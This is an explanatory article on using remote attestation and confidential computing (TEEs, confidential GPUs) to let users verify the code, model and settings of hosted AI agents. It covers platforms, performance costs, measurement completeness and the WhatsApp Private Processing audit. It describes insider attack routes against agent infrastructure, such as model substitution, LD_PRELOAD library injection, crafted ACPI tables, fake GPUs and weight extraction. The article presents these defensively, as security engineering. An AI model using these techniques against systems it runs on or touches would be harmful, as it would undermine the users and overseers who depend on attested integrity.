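# Remote Attestation for AI Agents: Confidential Computing as a Basis for Trust Services

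## What remote attestation is and why it matters for AI agents

Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance which software a computer has loaded. The computer's processor calculates a short code that identifies the software, signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and sends the signed code to whoever asked. Interest in remote attestation has grown with the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and acts with little human intervention. People often use agents that run on someone else's machine, and they ordinarily have no way to check what is running there.

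"Attestation" also has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the term to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, and to the paperwork in which a company documents its approved use of a model. Such paperwork is different from a statement signed by a processor.

### What an operator can do unseen

Suppose a small firm uses a bookkeeping agent hosted by a company it has never dealt with. The agent reads the firm's invoices, holds the password to its bank account, and has been instructed never to pay a new supplier without asking. It consists of a language model and an agent runtime, which is ordinary software that holds credentials, calls tools, and passes text to and from the model. Both run on machines that the hosting company, the operator, controls. The firm sees only the agent's messages and payments. The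 operator could delete the instruction about new suppliers, skip the check that enforces it, or copy every invoice, and the messages might look the same.

The operator could also save money by swapping the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this: using a smaller model when demand is high, storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization), skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper hidden prompt, reducing the reasoning budget, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question. A customer cannot detect any of these from the visible text if the operator does it only occasionally. Other parties may also interfere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. Outside evaluators also have no confirmation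 that the model they tested is the one customers get.

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that agents build up sensitive context over many sessions, hold credentials and call real services. A compromised cloud operator can read all of that and can alter a tool's output before it reaches the model. Prompt filters, output classifiers and tool sandboxes do not help against this attacker because they are software running on the operator's machine. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can read or bypass everything above it. A defence against the operator must therefore be based below the hypervisor, in the processor.

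### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation uses three tools from ordinary cryptography. The first is the hash, a short number calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who knows the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise that program without having a copy of it.

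A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

The checker still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Its issuer may need a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up to a root key that the checker has already decided to accept. Web browsers follow such a certificate chain each time they open a secure page. In attestation, the chain usually ends at the chip manufacturer's root key. Without this chain, as Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a checker would learn only that some key had signed the hash.

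### From the chip to the evidence

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's workload that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and other software. On a normal cloud machine, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. In the TEEs that cloud providers now offer, the processor encrypts that memory with keys that no software can reach. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time and can observe which memory the program uses and when, but it can read only encrypted data. Running software this way is called confidential computing.

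Isolation alone would be of little use to the bookkeeping firm, which cannot tell from outside whether a TEE is there or what it contains. So the hardware also takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. Where software starts in stages, each stage measures the next one before starting it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, give the example of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which in turn measures the operating system's kernel. A program thus never has to report on itself, because the layer beneath has taken its hash before the program runs a single instruction. Many systems keep the running result in a special register and update it by the rule

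new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each value depends on all earlier ones. Software that loads later can add to the record, but it cannot take anything out.

The processor then produces the evidence, also called a quote, which is a signed report containing the measurement and the state of the hardware, such as its firmware version. The report has room for a little extra data, usually including a random number sent by the party asking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The software in the TEE can also add a public key that it has just created. The firm can then encrypt its bank password with that key, and only the software that the processor measured can decrypt it.

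The root of trust is the key and hardware that a checker must trust because nothing below them can be checked. For a TEE, the checker must trust the chip maker's design, manufacturing and custody of the signing keys. Someone who could issue keys in the chip maker's name could sign a valid report for a machine that does not exist. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. The firm no longer has to trust the hosting company's claims about the software, but it does have to trust Intel, AMD or another chip maker, with which it has no contract and whose chips it cannot inspect.

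### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Birkholz and colleagues define roles that a person, organisation or device can take on.

- The attester produces evidence about itself, which someone else must appraise to judge how far it deserves trust.
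- The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision of its own, such as whether to grant access or send data.

In the example, the attester is the machine running the bookkeeping agent. The relying party is the firm, which must decide whether to hand over its bank password. The bank could be a second relying party, if it wanted to know what kind of program was sending it payment orders. The verifier might be a program on the firm's computer or a service run by an outside company.

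The verifier needs material from two other parties. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the chip can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. One organisation may hold several roles, but if the hosting company supplies the agent, the reference values and the verifier, the firm must again trust the hosting company's own claims.

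The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to any number of relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport issued at home. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier of its choice, as an employer checks an applicant's references.

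Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system being examined, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about that system. A verifier can report on trustworthiness, but the relying party decides whether to trust the system. Two relying parties may reasonably decide differently based on the same result. For example, one may accept it for an agent that drafts emails, while another may reject it for an agent that moves money.

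### How the hardware developed

The trusted platform module (TPM) came first. It is a tamper-resistant component that stores and signs measurements of a computer's start-up software, but it did not shield a running program from the machine's owner. Intel brought that protection to mass-market processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX keeps part of an application in an encrypted region of memory called an enclave (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*). Early enclaves had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) instead encrypted whole virtual computers, and its later version, SEV-SNP, lets the software inside request a fresh report at any time instead of only at launch. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions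 (TDX). A trusted execution environment that holds a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, is called a confidential virtual machine, and it can run an existing agent with few changes. Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which stayed outside the protected area until NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its H100. On the newer B200, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, and a relying party checks reports from both the processor and the GPU. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, though only 18% had it in production.

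### Confidentiality and integrity

Attested hardware is meant to provide two properties that people often confuse: confidentiality, which means the operator cannot see the data, and integrity, which means the operator cannot change the program undetected. Companies that use trusted execution environments (TEEs) in AI products mostly do so for privacy, but encrypted memory alone does not provide it.

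Encrypted memory does not stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Suppose the operator of the bookkeeping agent adds a line to the runtime that sends a copy of each invoice to another server. The memory stays encrypted, but the program still sends the invoices out. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity." The firm can believe that nobody reads its invoices only if it knows which program handles them, and it learns that from the measurement.

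For agents, there is also a dependence in the other direction. An operator who can read the bank password can log in to the bank and make the payment directly, without changing the agent's approved code.

Neither promise applies outside the TEE. Gloria Z describes a user who runs an OpenClaw bot, a kind of AI agent, in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, and confirms through attestation that it is running the exact software image the user chose. The bot calls Anthropic's Claude over the internet for its reasoning, so Anthropic receives every prompt. The operator of the machine still sees nothing, but a user who took the attestation to mean "my data stay private" would be mistaken about Anthropic. This user at least chose the software, whereas someone who relies on a stranger's agent sees a hash of code that the stranger wrote and still has to find out what that code does.

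### Why hardware, when zero-knowledge proofs exist

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows mathematically that a stated computation was carried out correctly, while hiding chosen parts of it, such as the model's weights. A provider could attach one to each reply, and anyone could check it without trusting a chip maker.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why. The prover must restate the model's work as equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime, and account for every intermediate value. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but the proofs need numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Proving has quickly become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word) with a model of 7 billion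 parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with a model of 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Even so, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU cost of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

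*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same B200 machine with and without TEE protection. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard software. The GPUs calculate at their usual speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. Older hardware does somewhat worse. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured losses of 4 to 8% on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a delay that users would notice. On these figures, a service that needs 100 GPUs would need a handful more to run in well-configured TEEs, or around 7,000 in total to prove every reply with FlashProve instead.

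A proof of this kind also covers less of an agent. It shows that a particular model produced a particular reply, but it does not cover the runtime that holds the bank password and sends the payment. The provider also still reads the prompt. The system in *NanoZK* (2026), for example, can hide a user's input from auditors but not from the company running the model. Two other techniques do hide the input from that company. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, and multi-party computation splits the work so that no participant sees the whole. Their privacy does not depend on which program the operator runs, so they are an exception to Gloria Z's rule, but they give an outsider no evidence that the promised model produced the reply. Forough and colleagues also report that these techniques add an overhead of a hundred to ten thousand times.

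The proofs have the advantage of not relying on the manufacturer. Song correctly objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to leaks. That shift is good for a firm worried about a careless or greedy hosting company, since Intel has little reason to help a hosting company cheat its customers. It is much worse for a government that distrusts the chip maker's home country.

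### The questions a relying party has to answer

Even with a valid signature from a genuine chip, the bookkeeping firm has several questions to answer before it hands over its password. If the answer to an early question is bad, the firm can't rely on the answers that follow.

1. Which parts of the agent run inside the protected hardware, and which run elsewhere?
2. Can anyone connect the measurement to source code that a person can read?
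3. Is the evidence genuine, recent and from the machine at the other end of the connection?
4. If the code is the approved code, what does that imply about how the agent will behave, given that a language model chooses its actions?
5. Which safety checks ran on a given occasion, and what did the agent do?
6. If the agent passes work to other agents, what is known about them?
7. What happens to earlier results, and to secrets already handed over, when someone breaks the hardware?
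8. Who runs the verifier, and why should the firm, its bank or a foreign government believe it?

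## Choosing the hardware and deciding which parts of the agent it covers

The bookkeeping firm learns nothing from attestation about software that runs outside the TEE. So whoever deploys the agent must decide which parts to put inside, and the choice of hardware limits the options.

Forough and colleagues divide an agent into five layers, which help in deciding what to protect:

- Perception takes in messages, documents and tool results, such as a supplier's invoice.
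- Planning is the language model's choice of what to do next, such as paying the invoice.
- Memory holds the current conversation, records of earlier sessions and the model's weights.
- Action means calling tools with the agent's credentials, such as sending a payment order to the bank.
- Coordination means exchanging messages and tasks with other agents, such as one that files tax returns.

### The platforms

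Intel SGX has a small trusted computing base and suits a password store or a short filter. Larger programs need additional software to run in it. Chrapek and colleagues ran language models in SGX with Gramine, a thin layer that provides operating system services inside the enclave. A program can slow down considerably when it uses a service that Gramine supports only partly, a problem the team encountered.

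An existing agent can run on ordinary Linux with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, but the firm must then trust that operating system and every service running in it. A flaw in any of them could expose the bank password, because the hardware does little to separate programs within the same virtual machine. With TDX, the deployer must also set up disk encryption, which Gramine handles automatically in SGX.

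Intel's and AMD's versions are close substitutes for a single agent, but they are less suitable for several agents that need to share data on one host. AMD encrypts each virtual machine with a different key, which prevents two of them from sharing protected memory. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) makes this sharing possible between its confidential virtual machines, called realms. Forough and colleagues describe a prototype, CAEC, in which two realms share one language model and need 17 to 28% less memory in total. Most uses of CCA for agents are still research prototypes.

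An AWS Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine split off from a server that a customer rents from Amazon. Amazon's hypervisor keeps the two apart, and Amazon signs the evidence. If the bookkeeping agent's hosting company rents its servers from Amazon, a Nitro Enclave can shut out the hosting company, but the firm still has to trust Amazon as both cloud operator and root of trust.

| Platform | What it isolates | Trusted computing base, besides the chip | Whose root key certifies the evidence | What it suits |
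|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | Small: the protected code and a thin system layer | Intel | Password stores, filters, single safety checks |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Large: its operating system and services, and Intel's TDX module | Intel | Whole agent runtimes; the processor side of a GPU system |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Large: its operating system and services, and AMD's security firmware | AMD | The same uses as TDX |
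| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (realm) | Large: its operating system and services, and the firmware that manages realms | The maker of the particular chip | Newer Arm servers and devices; agents that share memory |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented server | The enclave's software, and Amazon's hypervisor and Nitro hardware | Amazon | Agent runtimes whose users already trust Amazon |
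| NVIDIA confidential computing | A GPU and its protected memory | GPU firmware and driver, plus everything in the accompanying Intel or AMD virtual machine | NVIDIA, together with Intel or AMD | Large language models |

TDX or SEV-SNP is the sensible default for a complete agent in a public cloud, since both run ordinary software and can work with a protected GPU. SGX makes more sense when the deployer can separate one small component that matters more than the rest.

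A small model does not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in both SGX and TDX, and it produced text faster than people read. For smaller models, this contradicts the claim by Forough and colleagues that running models with billions of parameters entirely on a protected processor is impractical. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and with two processors it produced text more slowly than people read. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) likewise concludes that models of this size need protected GPUs, because a processor cannot move data to and from memory fast enough.

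### How a GPU joins the boundary

NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing, and no software can read it. A GPU in confidential mode starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then closes off a region of its memory. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, one firewall blocks the CPU from this region and another blocks neighbouring GPUs, according to ACM Queue. Data in the region are not encrypted, so the GPU can work on them at full speed.

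The GPU cannot protect an agent without help from the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, specify an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP. They describe how the two sides connect:

1. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. An eavesdropper on the connection cannot work out the key.
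2. The GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore puts encrypted copies of data and commands in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them there.
3. Both sides count the messages. If an attacker alters a message or sends an old one again, decryption fails.
4. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed evidence, and only then can programs run on the GPU.

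Separate reports from the processor and the GPU are not enough, because a dishonest operator could pair a valid processor report from one machine with a valid GPU report from another and run the model on an unprotected GPU.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* by nesting the GPU's report in the processor's. Their network rents out machines that belong to anonymous owners, any of whom may be dishonest. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU report and ties it to the user-data field of the TDX quote, which the processor signs. Intel's attestation service checks the quote. The network's key server then compares the measurements with the expected ones and checks the GPU report.

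The processor's signature shows only that software in this virtual machine presented this GPU report. The firm also needs to know that the software got the report over the encrypted connection from the GPU it is using. The firm can therefore trust the link between the two reports only as much as it trusts the measured start-up software that made it. Gloria Z describes a similar design at Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in TEEs, where a measured program starts first, fetches the GPU evidence and adds the outcome to the processor's report.

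NVIDIA also offers a service that checks both kinds of evidence together. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check typically runs once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

### Support for many GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B's 397 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each, while Asad and Grunseid report 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200. The model therefore needs at least three GPUs, and more to leave room for users' conversations. Confidential computing now works across several GPUs within a single machine, although older papers describe it as unavailable.

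NVIDIA's solution on Hopper is to give one customer the whole machine, assigning all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA made this mode generally available with CUDA 12.8. Traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, stays unencrypted, so this mode offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

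Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Customers received the hardware before the software that supports this feature. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and was told to wait for a later release. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. By the summer of 2026, several groups had published tests of large models on protected eight-GPU machines.

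Blackwell also allows several customers to share one machine. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the B300, where the operator can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran isolated customers side by side and found that GPUs within a group could exchange data directly at 510 gigabytes a second. They also found that a customer's attestation evidence does not cover the operator's software for configuring the switches between GPUs, or the routes that software sets up.

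Models that span several machines are harder to protect efficiently. In ordinary GPU clusters, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU to its host processor, then to the other machine's processor, and then to the second GPU. A newer standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the confidential virtual machine, but the system they tested did not yet support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation of its confidential computing technology with the Rubin architecture, in which NVLink connects a whole rack of GPUs.

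### What the protection costs in speed

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from almost no slowdown to more than double the wait for each token. Software accounts for most of the difference.

The processor steers the GPU by sending it commands, and in confidential mode every command goes through an encrypted channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time per command. The popular serving program vLLM sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds

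185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

This matches the result for Qwen3.5-9B, where a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 milliseconds with it. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Copying results back to the processor can also cause delays. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that serving software normally copies each new token in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy can block everything else until it finishes. Adapted versions of the software copy tokens in a separate thread so the main program can continue.

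The table shows the main results. "Adapted" means that the developers had changed the serving software for confidential mode.

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, no GPU | Llama 2 7B; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5–6% in SGX; 6–11% in TDX |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput |
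| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), adapted software; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests at once | 1.5% less throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models in vLLM | 13–27% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Models including Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | From about 30% to over 100% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Adapted software | As little as 1% more time per token |
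| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |

All these researchers except Chrapek and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zurich, work for companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it, so they have an interest in low figures. Still, two of the companies published the worst results in the table, and all of them trace the slowdown to traffic in and out of the GPU rather than to its calculations. The exact percentages are less certain because Yin and Wang ran each benchmark once, during limited access to the hardware, and Verma and Drean mostly relied on single runs. A deployer who hears a figure of 1 or 2% should ask which version of the serving software was tested.

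Agents may also do worse than these averages because they often read long inputs and write short replies. A tool call may be only a few dozen tokens long. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s with adapted software, protection reduced throughput by 1.1% for replies of 2,048 tokens but by 14.4% for replies of 256. A private agent for one small firm also sends few requests at once, which is when standard software performs worst.

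Yin and Wang found that protection more than doubled the time it took to restore a saved conversation to the GPU, but changing one scheduling setting removed nearly all of that delay. Starting a model on demand also takes longer. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the standard program and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for confidential mode.

### Runtime and model both inside

Putting the agent runtime and the model in protected hardware covers the most layers. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a research platform that does this with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100s. Omega treats models, model add-ons and tools as untrusted until it has measured them. Software inside the TEE checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs.

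For the bookkeeping firm, the evidence could then identify both the runtime that holds the bank password and the model that reads the invoices. If the start-up software hashes the model's weights, the hosting company cannot substitute a cheaper model without changing the evidence. The operator also cannot read the prompts. This arrangement protects the agent's perception and planning, and its actions until it sends a request to the bank.

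The hardware only partly covers the agent's memory. Forough and colleagues found that none of the deployed systems protects the long-term document stores that agents search. An operator can also restart a virtual machine from an old saved copy. The agent would still pass attestation, but it might have no record of last week's payments and make them again. To prevent this, the agent needs a counter or record that the operator cannot set back. The operator can see when the agent calls a tool and can shut the agent down at any time.

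This placement requires a model that can run on the chosen machine. Anyone can run an open-weight model there, and the owner of a secret model can allow it to run there without giving the hosting company a readable copy. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until the TEE passes attestation and a key server sends it the decryption key. The model's owner therefore relies on attestation, as the bookkeeping firm does.

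Some designs split the model to save protected computing power, keeping the sensitive parts in a TEE and running the rest on an ordinary GPU. TEESlice, for example, protects only the layers that contain the most private information. Such designs need caution because a common shortcut, reusing precomputed secrets to save time, is vulnerable to a 2026 attack cited by Forough and colleagues. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes and also worked on 405-billion-parameter versions.

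### Runtime inside, model behind an outside API

Many agents, like the OpenClaw bot in Gloria Z's example, use a model that runs only on the model owner's servers. The deployer can still protect the agent's runtime with TDX, SEV-SNP or a Nitro Enclave, none of which requires a GPU.

The evidence then covers the code that holds the password, stores local records and sends payments. It can also show that the runtime includes the firm's instruction about new suppliers in every prompt. It does not cover the planning done by the model, whose provider reads each prompt and could swap the model or change its reply. An encrypted web connection confirms which company's server answered, but not which model the company used.

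The deployer can limit the damage by enforcing important rules in the runtime. For example, if the runtime blocks any payment to a new supplier until the firm has approved it with a signed message, the rule holds whatever the model replies. If the rule is only an instruction to the model, the firm depends on the provider and on the model following it. Rules that ordinary code can check, such as limits on amounts and lists of approved accounts, therefore belong in the runtime.

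This placement suits a firm that worries about an unfamiliar hosting company but is willing to show its invoices to a well-known model provider. A firm that wants to hide its invoices from both could choose a provider that runs its models in TEEs. The runtime would then also be a relying party, because it would check the provider's evidence before sending a prompt. If the firm has confirmed that the runtime's measured code makes this check, it can rely on the code to do so each time.

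### Only a safety check inside

The smallest option is to protect only one program that inspects what the agent and the model do, such as a filter for harmful requests or a check on payment orders. The agent and the model stay on ordinary machines. The inspecting program can be small enough for SGX, and an outsider can read its code more easily than a whole agent's. It can sign a statement that it examined a particular input and reached a particular result.

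This protects part of the action layer, or part of the perception layer if the program inspects incoming text. The operator can still read the invoices, change the agent's instructions and replace the model. More importantly, the operator can leave out the check, and signed approvals for some payments don't prove that every payment was checked.

The deployer can close that gap by making the action impossible without the check. If only the protected program has the key that signs payment orders, and the bank rejects orders without that signature, the operator cannot bypass the program to send a payment. The program must also receive the actual order it signs, including the recipient and the amount. Otherwise the operator could give it a harmless description and attach the signature to a different payment. Checks on the agent's written replies are harder to enforce this way, because the operator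 can send the user unsigned text unless the user's software requires a signature.

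## Preparing an agent so that its code can be identified

A measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to software that people can examine. The bookkeeping firm needs a reliable way to derive the expected hash from source code, and that hash must cover everything that steers the agent. The developer has to arrange both before the agent starts.

### From source code to a published hash

The developer first cuts down the system image, the file from which the virtual machine starts. Gloria Z recommends keeping only the kernel, the application and the program that starts other programs. A package manager, a command shell or a remote login service would let someone change the software after the processor has measured it. A small image also leaves less for a reviewer to read.

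The next step is to pin every dependency, which means specifying each library, compiler and build tool by its hash so that the build fails if any of them has changed. If a build script instead fetches the latest version of a library, the same source code can produce different programs on different days.

Identical inputs can still produce different binaries, because build tools often write the current time or a folder name into the output file. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can get the same binary from the same source. A reviewer can then read the source, rebuild the image and calculate the expected measurement without having to trust the developer. Most projects do not yet have reproducible builds, according to Gloria Z.

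The usual substitute for a reproducible build is a trusted builder. A service such as GitHub Actions fetches the source, builds it and signs a statement that this source produced this file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for build security, sets requirements for such statements, and its higher levels require a build service, rather than the developer's own machine, to produce them. The firm has to trust the build service, and someone who broke into that service could sign a false statement. If the build were reproducible, anyone who repeated it would notice that the file didn't match the source.

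Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe what can happen without these controls. They work for Trail of Bits, a security company that Meta hired to audit Private Processing, a service that runs AI features such as message summaries in TEEs. Meta's staff were compiling the bootloader by hand and keeping it in internal storage. One engineer could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of certain hashes instead of all 32. Finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about

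2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts,

which an ordinary computer can manage. The altered bootloader would have gone through Meta's normal approval, and its measurement would have been the published one. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps a checksum for every outside binary, but at the end of the audit outsiders still could not rebuild the images.

Finally, the developer publishes the source code and the expected measurement, and records the release in a transparency log. The verifier uses the published measurement as its reference value.

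### How the components add up to one value

A toy version of the rule for extending a measurement shows how loading order affects the result. The rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds a number that stands for the next component, and keeps the last three digits, in place of a real hash function. The register starts at 0, and the numbers are 17 for the firmware, 42 for the kernel and 58 for the agent runtime.

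- Firmware: 0 × 7 + 17 = 17
- Kernel: 17 × 7 + 42 = 161
- Runtime: 161 × 7 + 58 = 1,185, which leaves 185

If the runtime loads before the kernel, the register goes from 17 to 177 and then to 281. Simple addition would give 117 in either order.

The order matters because each program can interfere with whatever loads after it. A program that starts before the bookkeeping agent's payment check can disable that check, and an unordered list of components would not show which started first. Suppose the operator inserts a program numbered 5 right after the firmware, so that the register holds 124. In the toy version, the inserted program could then add a component numbered 293 to bring the register to 161, the value it would have held without the insertion. With a real hash function, finding such a component is impractical.

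Some systems enforce the order instead of recording it. Each stage contains the expected hash of the next stage and stops if the hash is wrong. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes such a chain. The processor's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up arguments and a small initial file system, which contains the hash of the main file system. Anyone who changes a file in the main file system must also change the stored hash, which changes the launch measurement.

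### Inputs that the hash can miss

The harder problem is completeness. An operator who leaves the program untouched can often change what it does through its settings. In the bookkeeping agent, the risks would look like this:

| Input | What an operator could do with it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts) | Make the runtime load an extra library that copies invoices | Fix them in the image, or accept only listed names and harmless values |
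| Feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off) | Turn off approval for new suppliers | Keep them in a measured file, not on the operator's server |
| Start-up arguments | Start the agent in a debugging mode that logs everything | Include them in the launch measurement |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Delete the rule about new suppliers | Put its hash in a measured file |
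| Tool list | Add a tool that sends files out, or change the address of the bank | Hash the tool descriptions, addresses and permissions |
| Model weights | Substitute a cheaper or altered model | Hash the weights and everything needed to interpret them |

A measured file listing all these hashes is enough, provided that measured code checks the list and stops if anything differs. If an agent installs plugins while running, a measured loader needs to check each plugin in the same way before it runs. For a remote tool, the hash can cover the address and the description but not the code on the other company's server.

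Some inputs have to stay outside the measurement. Invoices arrive daily, and the firm may want to change its payment limit without a new release. The measured code should treat such inputs as possibly hostile. For example, it could accept a new payment limit only in a message signed by the firm. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the same rule for all data that a TEE loads, which should be either measured or distrusted.

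### What the WhatsApp audit found

Six consultants examined Private Processing for four weeks in February 2025, with full access to its source code. Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems and rated eight as high severity. Two of the eight would have let an insider at Meta take over the virtual machine while its measurement stayed correct.

One involved environment variables. The host machine gave the virtual machine a disk of unmeasured configuration files, one of which set variables for a start-up service. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load a chosen library before anything else. An engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as one of the expected files, and pointed the variable at it. The library would have run with full privileges and could have copied users' messages into the logs. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of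 variables, with values of at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The variables are still not measured, but a value without slashes cannot give the path to a library in another folder.

The other concerned the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies them. The consultants made a table for a nonexistent device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the table's hash with an expected hash, which is now part of the launch measurement.

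A third gap was that the virtual machines switched the GPUs into confidential mode without checking their signed evidence, so an insider could have inserted a fake GPU that recorded data. Meta added the check. The other high-severity findings concerned the build process, the transparency log, old evidence, firmware versions and the origin of the processors.

The consultants also found a less severe flaw. The virtual machine compared model weights and prompts with their logged hashes, but when the consultants altered a file, it printed an error and started the main service anyway. Meta corrected this too. Developers should test for such mistakes, which they can do by changing each input in turn and confirming that either the measurement changes or the agent does not start.

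By launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. The eight it left unfixed were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation mistakes rather than to the TEE model, and expects to see them in other deployments. A customer could not have found the two takeover flaws by comparing measurements, because every measurement would have matched.

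### Hashing the weights

A large model's weights usually fill many files, so a sound way to identify them is to list every file's name, length and hash in a fixed order and then hash the list. The list should also include the tokenizer and the settings for generating text. The start-up software should check the copy already in protected memory, because the operator could swap a file on an outside disk after it is checked but before it is loaded.

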